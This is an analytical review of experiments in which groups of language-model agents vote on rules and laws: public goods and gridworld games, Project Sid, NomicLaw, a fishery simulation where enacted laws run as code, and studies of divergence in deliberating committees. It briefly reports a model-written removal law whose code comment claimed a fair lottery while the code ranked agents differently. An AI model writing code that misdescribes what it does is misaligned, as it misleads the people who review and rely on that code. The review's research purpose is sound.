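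But using the same rules in every run isn't enough to make results similar. Groups without a constitution also have the same rules in every run, namely none, and in the gridworld their scores varied slightly more than those of the voting groups (0.106 against 0.091). In the public goods game their scores varied less in the first batch (0.019 against 0.032) and about as much in the second (0.033 against 0.031), mostly because of one high-scoring run. So there is no clear sign that voting makes outcomes more variable. Scores under the searched rules vary so little largely because "contribute 10 tokens" leaves the agents almost nothing to decide.

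The seeds explain little of the variation either. The two batches of voting runs at a factor of 1.5 used the same ten seeds, and the correlation between their scores is about −0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten pairs.

Repeating a search can also produce a different rulebook. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, developed the search method in a 40-turn version of the gridworld. At each step, the program picks an existing rulebook, usually one of the best so far, and asks the model to improve it based on its scores. The program then runs two simulations with the new version and keeps that version if it scores higher than similar rulebooks or is of a new kind. The most successful search began with an adversarial rulebook that scored zero. It reached a score of 0.577 after 23 steps, when it found a rule that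 agents should deposit any useful resource immediately.

That search kept three populations of rulebooks and copied the best ones between them every five steps. Three other searches used a single population, and their best scores were 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255. The lowest-scoring search found its best rulebook at step 7 and did not improve on it in the remaining 23 steps. Its agents spent 65% of their actions on communication and 25% on productive work. Since the program mostly edits its best rulebooks, it presumably kept producing variants of one that led agents to communicate heavily, and small edits weren't enough to change that. This resembles lock-in, although a program chose the rulebooks and the agents did not vote on them.

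Kumar and colleagues argue that using several populations prevents this, because a failing population can adopt a good idea from another. The argument is sensible, but they ran only two such searches, and the weaker one reached 0.530, slightly below the best single-population search. In describing the failures, they also give two different scores for the first single-population search, 0.364 and 0.18.

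The gridworld rulebook that Niranjani and colleagues tested has the same seven rules, in the same order, as the winner of this earlier search. They say their search started from a blank constitution, whereas Kumar and colleagues started from the adversarial one. The two papers share several authors, so reuse seems more likely than two searches finding the same rules.

### How the voted rulebooks differed

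Niranjani and colleagues published the full text of three voted rulebooks, the best-scoring one from each game. For the other 27 runs, they list only which types of rule the final constitution contained, based on a search for keywords. In the public goods game, the ten runs produced six different combinations:

| Types of rule in the final constitution | Seeds | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, redistribution, minimum contribution | 42, 44, 48, 50 | 0.396, 0.410, 0.419, 0.331 |
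| The same three and some other type | 47, 51 | 0.364, 0.373 |
| Penalty, redistribution | 43 | 0.407 |
| Penalty, minimum contribution | 46 | 0.362 |
| Penalty, some other type | 45 | 0.328 |
| Some other type only | 49 | 0.371 |

A group's score was only weakly related to the types of rule it had. The four groups in the top row had the same combination of types, yet their scores cover almost the entire range of the ten runs. The group with none of the three common types scored near the middle.

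These combinations also don't show that early votes shaped later ones. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and seven of those pairs match on every type. If each type had appeared independently of the others, as often as it actually did, we would expect about five matches. A difference of two could easily be due to chance. Early rules may still have influenced later ones, but ten runs and a handful of keywords could reveal only the strongest effects.

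Runs of the other two games ended with more similar rules. All 20 gridworld and trading runs ended with both a penalty and a minimum requirement, while redistribution appeared in three of the gridworld runs and five of the trading runs. The model seems to have a strong tendency to write minimum requirements with penalties attached, whatever the game. An urn that starts with many balls of one colour should also give similar results across runs.

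However, rules that match the same keyword can require very different behaviour. Niranjani and colleagues quote one voted rule that set a minimum contribution of 7 tokens. The group with seed 48 also had a minimum contribution, but it was 1% of a player's wealth, and the group capped contributions at 10%. A player with 60 tokens therefore had to contribute between 0.6 and 6 tokens, and couldn't legally contribute all 10 until they had saved 100.

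The three full texts show agents building on earlier rules. In the public goods game, the agents lowered an existing minimum. In the gridworld rulebook, one summary describes softening penalties and another describes raising a redistribution pool to 12%. The trading rulebook refines the conditions for suspending a warning. The paper gives no vote counts or rejected proposals, so we can't tell how close any group came to adopting different rules.

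Many of the rules also refer to things that don't exist in the game. The gridworld group voted for a 5% cut in an agent's "resource share", but the game as described gives agents no such share. The trading group exempted certain agents from elimination, but the constitution has no effect on the overseer. The trading group still scored 0.511, the highest of the 30 trading runs, though this may just have been luck.

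If the four votes in a 40-turn game come at turns 10, 20, 30 and 40, the last one takes place after play has ended. Any rule that passes then appears in the final constitution without having affected the score. The overseer has also removed at least three of the six agents by that point, so if only survivors vote, two or three agents decide the final text, and each ballot matters much more than it would among six.

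### Why no voting group adopted costly punishment

The rulebook found by search for the public goods game has three rules. Players should contribute 10 tokens, announce that they will do so, and spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less in the previous round. Niranjani and colleagues report that no voting group proposed such a punishment rule in 30 runs. They argue that the structure of self-government makes a group reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members, and that this reluctance does not affect an outside search.

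The 30 runs are ten seeds in each of the three games. Players can pay to punish one another only in the public goods game. Gridworld agents could in principle threaten to attack rule-breakers, but traders have nothing comparable, so only ten runs test the claim directly. Even if voting groups adopted a punishment rule a quarter of the time, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten runs produced one. The second batch included another 30 voting runs of the public goods game, which would have been a much better test, but the paper reports only their scores.

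The published breakdown covers only rules in the final constitutions, so it would omit a punishment rule that the group voted down, or passed and later repealed. Niranjani and colleagues state that every proposed penalty was administrative, meaning that the simulation or the overseer would apply it, but they don't publish the proposals.

The structural explanation has a more serious problem, which is that 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty. Groups that vote for fines, warnings and suspensions aren't reluctant to sanction their members. What they didn't do was ask any member to pay for the sanction. Each agent might prefer to leave the cost to someone else, which would be a structural reason of a different sort. Or the agents may simply have assumed that an authority would enforce whatever they wrote, as governments do in most of the text that a language model learns from. (In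 Rehm's fishery, software really does enforce the laws.)

The prompts may also explain the difference. The search prompt lists the punishment action with its price and effect, and a separate evaluation prompt includes the question of whether a rulebook uses punishment strategically. The prompt for proposing amendments contains the constitution, a summary of the game so far and the agent's own contributions, but no list of actions. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rules in both conditions, so it can write a punishment rule when its prompt mentions punishment. The search also had 30 rounds of revision with a score after each, while the voters had four sessions and no debate in which an agent could have argued for punishment. Another model might behave differently under the same prompts.

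Letting the agents vote on the punishment rule found by search would help separate some of these explanations. If they passed it, the problem would lie in what they think of proposing, but if they rejected it, reluctance would be a much more plausible explanation.

It's also unclear how much punishment contributed to the success of the searched rules. At a factor of 1.0, contributions can't change the group's total wealth, so any shortfall in productivity must come from punishment. Each punishment token removes 4 tokens of wealth, one from the punisher and three from the target. A productivity of 1 corresponds to 2,400 tokens (six players, 40 rounds, 10 tokens each). Out of a possible 0.75, the groups averaged 0.654 without a constitution and 0.731 with voted rules. These gaps imply that players spent about 58 punishment tokens per game without a constitution and about 11 with voted rules.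 Under the searched rules they spent almost none.

Niranjani and colleagues write in an appendix that conflict was zero in all these runs, but their published stability scores match the spending figures. So agents punished one another without any rule telling them to, and voting groups did so less. Under the searched rules, nearly everyone obeyed the instruction to contribute, which left hardly anyone to punish. The threat of punishment may have helped persuade them to contribute, or the instruction alone may have been enough. Niranjani and colleagues believe that the missing punishment rule explains much of the difference in performance, but they didn't test the searched rulebook without its punishment rule.

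In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a paper by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues for a conference in May 2026, agents can punish each other without the group voting to allow it. The agents harvest a shared resource that regrows fastest at half its capacity. They don't know the formula that turns effort into payoffs, so they have to work out the consequences from what happens to them and to others. Each round, an agent decides how hard to harvest and whether to pay to punish someone, after seeing what a few others did. Every agent then proposes a short norm in ordinary language, the group votes, and all the agents see the winning text in the next round. Each agent judges for itself whether someone has broken the norm.

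The same framework has a version with simple rule-following agents, in which each agent proposes a harvest limit and the group adopts the median. If the proposals are 4, 5, 6, 9 and 20, the limit is 6, and it stays at 6 if the last agent proposes 200 instead. Language-model agents lack this protection against extreme proposals because the winning text applies word for word, so one agent's odd phrasing can become the norm for everyone. Gupta and colleagues started groups with altruistic or selfish strategies in rich and scarce environments, and found systematic differences between models in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms. These differences are a reason to be careful about generalizing from tests of one model to what self-governing agents will or won't punish.

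### How lobbyists and the mix of models affect a vote

In the 2024 tax experiment of *Project Sid*, much of the difference between runs came from influencers, agents prompted to campaign about taxes. Each run had 25 voters and three influencers, who either all campaigned for higher taxes or all campaigned for lower ones. A run lasted 20 minutes, with five tax collections before the constitution changed and five after. The agents commented on the constitution after five minutes, voted after seven and received the new text after ten. Each of the three set-ups was run four times with each kind of influencer, for 24 runs in total.

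When the constitution could change, groups with pro-tax influencers ended up paying more tax and groups with anti-tax influencers paid less. When the constitution was frozen, payments stayed flat with both kinds of influencer, so campaigning alone didn't change what the agents paid. In the third set-up, the designers removed the modules for social awareness, goals and grounding, and payments rose after the amendment whichever side the influencers were on.

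One anti-tax group's new tax rate may have come from a prompt. The published prompt for an anti-tax influencer describes 20% as far too high and suggests about 5–10%, the same range the group adopted. The influencers also sent comments to the election manager who drafted the amendments, so the figure could have reached the ballot without the influencers persuading many voters. Each run had only one vote, so no group could revise its decision or build on it. The experiment is good evidence that a few committed agents can push a group's rules in a chosen direction, but it can't show whether the effect would last.

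The mix of models in a group can affect which laws pass as much as any campaign can. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave agents legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, justified it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. In the mixed groups, ten agents each ran on a different open model, and each of the four dilemmas was run six times. Of the 120 rounds, 30 ended without a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama2 won 16, while Gemma3 and Llama3 won one each. Differences that large would be very unlikely if all the models had the same chance of winning (p = 0.0000003). Swapping one model for another could therefore change which laws a group passes, even with the same dilemma and voting rule.

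Hota and Jokinen also ran groups of five agents that shared a model, once for each dilemma and model. In some of these groups, agents voted for themselves far more often than in the mixed groups, where no model did so more than 44% of the time. The rate was 87% for Llama2 agents and 74% for Qwen3 agents. Hota and Jokinen see this as a sign that diversity makes agents less insular, which may be right, but the scoring also gives agents a reason to vote for themselves. An agent gets 10 points if its proposal wins, and each agent gets 5 if the round is undecided. If all five vote for themselves, they get 25 points between them, compared with 10 if one of them wins.

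Some of their other comparisons mostly reflect the difference in group size. They report that the density of voting links was 0.11 in mixed groups and 0.25 in same-model groups. But when every agent casts one vote, density is 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.11 for ten agents and 0.25 for five. First movers won 12% of the time in mixed groups and 25% in same-model groups. Picking a winner at random would give 10% and 20%, so going first gives at most a small advantage.

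*NomicLaw* takes its name from Suber's game Nomic but leaves out players' ability to amend rules they have already passed. Agents remember earlier rounds and can copy a winning argument, but the laws they choose never apply to them. Hota and Jokinen also didn't test whether competing proposals differed in substance or only in wording. A model might therefore win often because its ideas are better, or only because it is better at phrasing an idea that all ten models share.

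## An experiment in which enacted laws run as code

The laws in Rehm's fishery take effect automatically, unlike the penalties that groups voted for in the public goods game. A vote can therefore change how much an agent may catch or whether it stays in the game. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original simulation, GovSim, whose agents could discuss how much to fish but couldn't make laws.

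Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Candidates write agendas and the one with the most votes becomes leader, but each agent still decides in private how much to catch. Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6%, so a vote can help even when agents don't have to obey the leader.

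### From proposal to running law

A run of Rehm's fishery lasts up to 12 rounds, and one model plays all five agents. After each catch and discussion, an agent can write a new law, amend or repeal an old one, or do nothing. A law can set catch limits, move money between the agents' savings and a common treasury, change the share of an illegal catch that the software confiscates, or remove agents from the group. A law can't change the voting rule, though each removal leaves fewer voters.

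Before the vote, the software tests each law and rejects any that creates or destroys resources, leaves the group with no members, or sets a limit so low that an agent's catch and savings together fall short of the 7 units it needs. The law's author sees the errors and gets up to two attempts to fix them. Voters then see the law's name and author, a one-sentence summary by the same model, and a list of the law's immediate changes, but not the code. If the law would remove Kate this round, the list includes the line "Kate: REMOVED from the game". If it removes agents only when the stock falls below some level, and the stock is still above that level, the list shows no removal.

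A law keeps running until the group repeals it, so it can have effects that its preview didn't show. One group running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted 5–0 for a law whose preview showed all five agents in the game with a limit of 7 each. The code also limited every catch to an equal share of the fish in the lake, and each round it removed any agent whose limit and savings added up to less than 7. Five agents without savings all fall below that threshold once the lake holds fewer than 35 units. Two rounds after the vote, the law removed four of the five agents.

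Some laws failed in the opposite way. In another run, a redistribution law topped up poor agents' accounts without deducting the money from the treasury. The law passed its preview because no agent was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment. Whenever an agent did become poor enough, the software reversed the payment because it had created money out of nothing.

### How many agents the lake can feed

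Every run starts with 100 units of fish. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity then falls by up to 15 units a round until it reaches 56. If all five agents then keep taking the 35 units a round that they need, the fish run out within three rounds:

- 56 − 35 = 21, which doubles to 42
- 42 − 35 = 7, which doubles to 14
- 14 is less than 35, so the next catch empties the lake

*n* agents can hold the stock steady if the lake has 14*n* units, because they take half and the other half doubles. A lake with 56 units can feed four agents, one with 42 can feed three, and one with 14 can feed only one. The group has to lose one member if it acts immediately, two if it waits one round, and four if it waits two rounds.

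The agents also cannot vote for stricter catch limits, because the software doesn't allow a limit below 7 for an agent without savings. The limits of five such agents therefore add up to at least 35.

Rehm also ran a milder version in which the capacity falls to 65. If the agents take half the capacity each round, they get 50 + 42.5 + 35 + (9 × 32.5) = 420 units over 12 rounds, exactly what five agents need. They can all survive, but only by saving the early surplus. For the harshest lake, the same sum is 379.5 units.

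### Whether lawmaking helped the groups survive

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five seeds for each model and lake. In the control runs, agents could talk but couldn't make laws. A run counts as intact if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Deliberately removing agents doesn't count against it, so a run that ends with a single agent can still be intact.

| Lake capacity | Intact without lawmaking | Intact with lawmaking |
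|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the plentiful lake, 30 of 40 runs were intact with lawmaking, compared with 21 of 40 without it. When Rehm paired the runs by model and seed, 25 pairs had the same outcome with and without laws. In the other 15 pairs, the run with laws did better 12 times and worse three times. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (p = .035), but correcting for the six such tests raises p to .211. The benefit is therefore plausible but not established, and there is little sign of one under scarcity.

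The results for individual models also make it harder to credit the laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from zero intact runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. GPT-5.4 Nano rose from four to five, but its agents never passed a law in any of the three lakes, so the extra success must have come from chance or from something else about the lawmaking set-up, such as the time agents spent thinking about rules.

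### The laws that voters passed and rejected

Across the three lakes, agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them:

| Type of law | Proposed | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 1,012 | 358 | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 641 | 150 | 23.4% |
| Removal, victims shown in the preview | 366 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Removal, no victims shown | 98 | 7 | 7.1% |
| Other | 54 | 10 | 18.5% |

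The software handles most compliance with the laws, and agents often proposed removals. Rehm concludes that the main obstacle was getting laws passed, and the table supports this for removal laws. In the harshest lake, five agents needed more than the sustainable catch, which removals could fix but catch limits couldn't. Voters there passed 3% of removals and 33% of catch limits.

Self-interest explains part of this. Almost all removal bills (689 of 701, including those from the variants described below) set a general criterion without naming an agent, so authors often learned from the preview whom their own rule would remove. In the ordinary voting runs and those with a reserve, authors voted for their own removal bill 66% of the time when the preview listed only other agents, and 19% of the time when it listed the author. But in the harshest lake, even agents whom a bill would have spared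 voted for it only 18% of the time. Many of these bills were also drastic. Of the 118 whose previews listed any agents, 91 would have removed at least two at once, and only one of those passed.

That bill, written by an agent in a group running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed four of the five agents, including its author. It passed 3–2, and all three yes votes came from agents it removed. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game, which is the same for agents who all started together. The remaining agent reached round 12, and the run was the only one of the 40 with the harshest lake and ordinary voting to stay intact.

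### Reasoning, a single ruler and a reserve

Rehm then changed one part of the system at a time, always in the harshest lake. In one variant, the models used extended reasoning before they proposed and voted. In another, a single ruler enacted laws without a vote. In the last, the treasury started with 100 units, which agents could use only by passing a law to distribute them.

| Variant | Intact runs | All proposals enacted | Removal laws enacted |
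|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 1 of 40 | 24% | 5 of 147 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | 62% | 47 of 156 |
| Single ruler | 6 of 40 | 100% | 32 of 32 |
| Reserve of 100 | 11 of 40 | 24% | 5 of 49 |

Compared with ordinary voting, the improvement has an uncorrected p-value of .006 for reasoning, .002 for the reserve and .062 for the single ruler.

Groups with a single ruler failed in 34 of 40 runs even though every removal law took effect, so ratification was not the only obstacle. These groups also enacted slightly fewer laws than ordinary groups, 3.27 a run against 3.73, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the vote. Groups with extended reasoning enacted 10.62 laws a run.

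Rehm attributes the success of reasoning to more removal bills and a higher chance of passing them. The evidence for the higher chance of passing is much clearer, because the number of bills rose only from 147 to 156. Voters with extended reasoning passed nearly every kind of bill more often, including catch limits, whose passage rate rose from 33% to 87%. GPT-5.4 Nano, which had proposed no removal laws before, proposed 29 of the 47 that passed.

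The reserve and extended reasoning each produced 11 intact runs, but all 11 with reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the 11 with the reserve kept all five agents. The reserve was easily large enough, because a group that catches 28 units a round is 7 short, or 63 over nine rounds at the lowest capacity. In most of the 29 failures, the group presumably overfished or never passed a law that paid the money out properly.

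Runs that removed an agent early were more likely to survive. Among runs that removed anyone, all seven whose first removal came in rounds 0–2 ended intact, compared with one of six whose first removal came in round 6 or later. The fishery arithmetic gives a reason to expect early removal to help, but this is a correlation in 13 runs, and Rehm treats it as only suggestive. A group that can agree on a painful law in round 1 may also be better at restraining its catch, and a group that waits until round 6 may be reacting to a collapse that has already begun. An experimenter could test whether timing itself matters by having the software remove an agent in round 1 of some randomly chosen runs and in round 6 of others.

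### The same removal on different ballots

Removal bills that listed no victims passed more often than those that did. In the harshest lake, across the three variants with voting, 34.1% of the bills that listed no victims passed, compared with 6.2% of those that listed them. This could be because the bills without victims were milder, better written or voted on at a calmer moment. Rehm therefore ran two experiments outside the live game, each of which presented one law to many voters.

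In the frozen-ballot experiment, agents voted on a law that would permanently remove one named agent. Rehm tested three levels of fish scarcity, varied whether the law removed the voter or another agent, and put one of 11 notes or no note at the top of the prompt. Running every combination five times on eight models, each in two reasoning modes, produced 5,760 ballots. Without a note, voters approved another agent's removal half the time and their own 15% of the time. In the harshest lake, they approved their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised that figure to 91%, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5%.

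Both notes are four sentences long, though Rehm attributes this effect to a single sentence, and the one on duty also promises that sacrifice will be rewarded. The notes about the victim had weaker effects than one might expect. Voters' approval of removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when they read that the victim would not survive for long, and by 28 points when they read that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning. Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots in all 12 conditions, so the notes changed how they voted far more than how often they reported a concern.

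The preview-replay experiment used a law from one of the live runs. Once the stock falls to a threshold, this law limits everyone's catch and removes any agent that can't meet its needs. In one version, Rehm set the threshold just above the current stock, so the law removed an agent immediately and the ballot named that agent. In the other version, the threshold was 10 units, so the law had no immediate effect and the ballot listed none. Voters approved the immediate removal on 8.3% of individual ballots and the deferred one on 54.7%. In 222 matched pairs a voter approved only the deferred version, and in four pairs a voter approved only the immediate one.

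Rehm also wrote versions that raised the struggling agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. These got 60.1% when immediate and 63.0% when deferred, so voters weren't simply objecting to laws that act immediately. Removing the agent instead of helping it lowered support for a bill by about 52 points when the removal was immediate and visible, and by about 8 points when it was deferred.

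This is causal evidence because Rehm chose which version each voter saw and kept the rest of the situation the same. But changing the threshold changes what the law does as well as how it looks. A removal that might happen later is a milder law than one that will certainly happen now, and a voter could reasonably prefer it. A follow-up experiment separated timing from naming:

| Removal takes effect | Victim's name not shown | Victim's name shown |
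|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Within each row, only the ballot differs. For the deferred law, one ballot adds a true line about the agent that the law would remove. The line cut voters' approval of their own removal from 53.8% to 15.3%, and of another agent's from 56.1% to 50.6%. The voters could already have worked out who was at risk, because the prompt listed every agent's catch and savings. In a live group of five, one voter is the agent at risk. If all five voted independently at these rates, the line would cut the chance of a majority from 60% to 38%. A designer who changed only the preview could therefore change which laws a group ends up with.

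The direction of the effect depends on the model. Showing another agent's name lowered approval of that agent's deferred removal by 33 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised it by 33 points with Mistral Small 4. The experiment covered only eight models, so it's also unclear how well the averages would hold for others.

Within a single set-up, the preview's format never changes, but its contents depend on the state of the lake. In one run with extended reasoning, a Sonnet group voted 3–2 in round 3 for a law that would cut the membership once the stock fell below 60% of capacity. The stock was still above that level, so the preview on the ballot listed no agents to be removed. The law removed an agent the next round, and the group reached round 12 without starvation. If the law's author had proposed it one round later, the preview would probably have named an agent, and a bill that passed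 by one vote could easily have failed. Small differences in fishing or timing can therefore produce different laws even if every agent's attitude to removal stays the same.

### How far runs of one model differed

Every run begins with the same lake and five agents with no savings, so runs of one model start almost identically. They often ended alike too. In the plentiful lake with lawmaking, 10% of pairs of runs from the same model differed in whether the group stayed intact, compared with 42% of pairs from different models. Most of the variation in survival in that setting therefore came from the choice of model.

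Without lawmaking, 35% of pairs of runs from the same model had different outcomes. So lawmaking seems to have made the runs more alike, perhaps because catch limits stopped a few careless catches from ruining the lake. Part of the explanation is that five of the eight models succeeded in every run with laws, so their outcomes did not vary. With only five runs per model, one different result changes these percentages noticeably.

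GPT-5.4 Mini is an extreme case. In all five runs in the plentiful lake, its agents caught an average of 35 units a round, shared equally, whether or not they could make laws. In the harshest lake with ordinary voting, all five runs ended after seven rounds, but with extended reasoning, three runs stayed intact and two didn't. How much repeated runs of the same model vary can therefore depend on the set-up.

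A model's unpredictability may not come from its individual votes. On the frozen ballots without extended reasoning, Haiku and Sonnet gave the same answer in all five repeats of every condition. But Sonnet's five live runs with ordinary voting in the harshest lake had different outcomes. In one, the group removed four agents in round 5 and stayed intact. In another, the group first voted to remove a named agent in round 8, after an agent had already starved. The most likely explanation is that the groups were voting on different bills in different situations. A yes-or-no answer also leaves less room for chance than a long discussion or a new piece of code.

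Runs can end differently by chance even without voting. Piatti and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times in each of three scenarios at temperature 0, and the shared resource lasted the full 12 months in eight of the 15 runs. Since eight isn't a multiple of five, at least one scenario must have had some runs in which the resource lasted and others in which it didn't.

The best institution also varied by model. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept the group intact in all five runs with a reserve and in none with extended reasoning. Qwen 3.5 122B succeeded in four of five runs under a single ruler and in none with a reserve. These figures measure survival, so two runs counted as intact can have very different laws. For example, one group may have kept five members by taxing large catches, while another may have voted out all but one.

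## Experiments that rerun the same group or change only its start

Rehm ran each configuration five times and Niranjani and colleagues ran each of theirs ten times, so chance could have had a large effect on their results. In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran the same committee about 20 times under each set of conditions and measured how far apart the runs were after every round. Their committees give policy advice rather than make their own rules, but the results show how quickly groups that start alike can reach different conclusions.

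### Twenty runs of one committee

Five agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 questions include two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and nearly all offer three options. In one health question, the agents choose among a single-payer system, a public option and regulated multi-payer insurance. Each round, every agent writes a short argument and states how it divides its support among the options, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agents see the last 15 arguments, which cover three rounds, and a table of everyone's current numbers. After round 20, they cast private ballots and the majority decides.

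The average of the five agents' numbers is the committee's position in that round. The distance between runs in round *t* is

D(*t*) = average over all pairs of runs of √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + (*a*₃ − *b*₃)²),

where *a* and *b* are the positions of the two runs in a pair. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. If one run stands at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between them is 0.14. The largest possible distance is 1.41, when each committee puts all its support behind a different option.

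Shimao and colleagues then fit a straight line to the logarithm of D(*t*) over rounds 3 to 20 and call its slope λ. Over those 17 rounds the fitted distance grows by a factor of e^(17λ). These are the results for the health question at temperature 0:

| Committee | λ | Growth in distance from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, five roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
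| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, five roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The one-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini on OpenAI's servers, where temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. When Shimao and colleagues sent the model the same prompt 20 times, they found variation in roughly 40–50% of trials. Raising the temperature made little difference. On one of the immigration questions, the committee with roles had a λ of 0.0838 at temperature 0 and 0.0822 at 0.7.

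Shimao and colleagues read a positive λ as exponential divergence, in which differences between runs lead to larger ones. But λ is positive whenever the distance between runs tends to grow, exponentially or not. If every run took a random step each round and nothing amplified the differences, the average distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and fitting the same line to rounds 3–20 would give a λ of about 0.051. If the runs moved apart at a constant speed, λ would be about 0.102. All four values in the table are below 0.102, and three are near or below 0.051.

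So the index can't separate amplification from the steady accumulation of small accidents, which is a realistic alternative because a hosted model can introduce a new accident at every call. When Shimao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rounds 2,000 times for the immigration question, the real λ was far higher than the shuffled values (p < 0.001). This shows that the distance grew over time, but a random walk would pass the same test.

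Shimao and colleagues describe λ as an empirical index of instability and limit their claims to the committees they tested. Despite the paper's title, they don't claim chaos in the strict mathematical sense.

### What roles, a chair and a shorter memory change

The index also measures how fast runs separate, not whether they reach different decisions. The two can come apart, as the immigration question shows:

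| Committee on the immigration question | λ | Runs that missed the commonest decision | Median round of first majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No roles | 0.0045 | 0% | 1 |
| Five roles | 0.0838 | 45% | 2 |
| Roles, without the chair's instructions | 0.0304 | 0% | 16 |
| Roles, without the equity instructions | 0.0413 | 25% | 2 |
| Roles, six wordings of the question | 0.0300 | 33% | 2 |

Two rows have a λ of about 0.03, but every run reached the same decision in one, while a third of the runs didn't in the other.

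The third column matters more to anyone who has to rely on such a committee. With roles, nine of the 20 runs ended with something other than the most common decision, so two runs picked at random would disagree at least 52% of the time. Without roles, all 20 runs ended with the same decision, and a majority had formed in the first round every time. GPT-4.1-mini seems to be strongly biased towards one answer to this question. The roles counteract that bias by giving four of the agents different priorities: aggregate welfare, individual rights, equity and security. The fifth agent, the chair, is told to combine the others' views and help the committee towards a consensus.

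The chair accounts for much of the instability. It changed its preferred option 2.76 times per run on average, while every other agent averaged less than one change, and the rights agent only 0.09. When Shimao and colleagues deleted the chair's instructions but kept the agent, all 20 runs reached the same decision. A plausible explanation is that the other four agents often split evenly, so the chair casts the deciding vote, and small differences in what it has just read determine its choice. Without the chair's instructions, however, the median committee needed 16 rounds to form a majority instead of two. The effect on λ was in the same direction on all five questions where they tested it, but the confidence interval excluded zero on only two.

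Another of their experiments suggests that close votes explain much of why repeated runs end with different decisions. They froze five runs of the immigration committee partway and continued each one 30 times at temperature 0.7. The average distance between the continuations rose by only 0.054, which is like moving four percentage points of support from one option to another. Yet 40% of ordinary runs at the same temperature reached a decision other than the most common one. When a committee is split three to two, a majority member whose slight preference shifts to the other option barely changes the average but reverses the result. This can happen in any vote near the threshold, even without path dependence.

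The evidence that roles increase divergence is weaker across all 12 questions than on the immigration and health questions alone. Shimao and colleagues write that one-model committees without roles generally diverge the least. But in their figures for temperature 0, roles raised λ on six questions and lowered it on the other six. The average λ was 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without, and the immigration question alone accounts for more than half of that difference. At temperature 0.1, roles raised λ on eight of the 12 questions.

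It's also hard to say how much of the instability comes from mixing models. The mixed committees combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Shimao and colleagues compared them with committees made up entirely of GPT-4.1-mini, which was unusually steady. On the immigration question without roles, its λ was 0.0045, the lowest of the five models tested in one-model committees, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.0693. A mixed committee may diverge more because its members differ from one another, or only because some of them are less repeatable individually. A fairer test would compare the mixed committee with the average of one-model committees built from each of its members.

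Shortening the agents' memory had more consistent effects. Cutting the visible arguments from 15 to three lowered λ on all four questions where Shimao and colleagues tried it, and cutting them to one lowered it on both questions tested. The agents still saw the table of everyone's current preferences but lost most of the earlier arguments, which fits the idea that old arguments help to push runs apart. In a group that writes its own constitution, agents with a shorter conversation memory would likewise still see the rules. Shimao and colleagues leave open whether a committee can be made more stable in this way without deciding worse.

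Shimao and colleagues also tested six wordings of the immigration question, including a bureaucratic one, a conversational one and one with synonyms. GPT-4o judged every pair of versions to mean nearly the same. Four versions led the committee to one option and two led it to another. The researchers call this result directional, but even that overstates the evidence, because each version had a single run and repeated runs of the original wording split 11 to nine. Six tosses of a fair coin split four to two 47% of the time. On a hosted model, a researcher would need many runs of each wording to learn whether the wording mattered.

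### One changed word in an exact replay

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) instead removed the background variation altogether. They used the health question and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which always chose the highest-scoring token (a word or part of one). The model reproduced the original tokens in all 1,280 replays of individual responses and in all 16 replays that continued to the end of the committee's discussion.

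Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then disturbed the model's internal state at a single token, choosing some tokens where the two best candidates had almost the same score and others where one candidate was far ahead. The disturbances ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the size of the internal state. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 attempts (11.8%) where the candidates were close, and in none of 2,560 attempts where one was far ahead. Disturbances of 10% or less changed the text in 142 of 3,840 attempts where the candidates were close. The pattern held on five other policy questions, with only three changes in 1,820 attempts at tokens where one candidate was far ahead.

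To test whether a changed word affected what the other agents did, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions run to round 20. The text stayed different in all 15, but preferences or the decision later changed in only four, and the committee ended up choosing a different policy in three.

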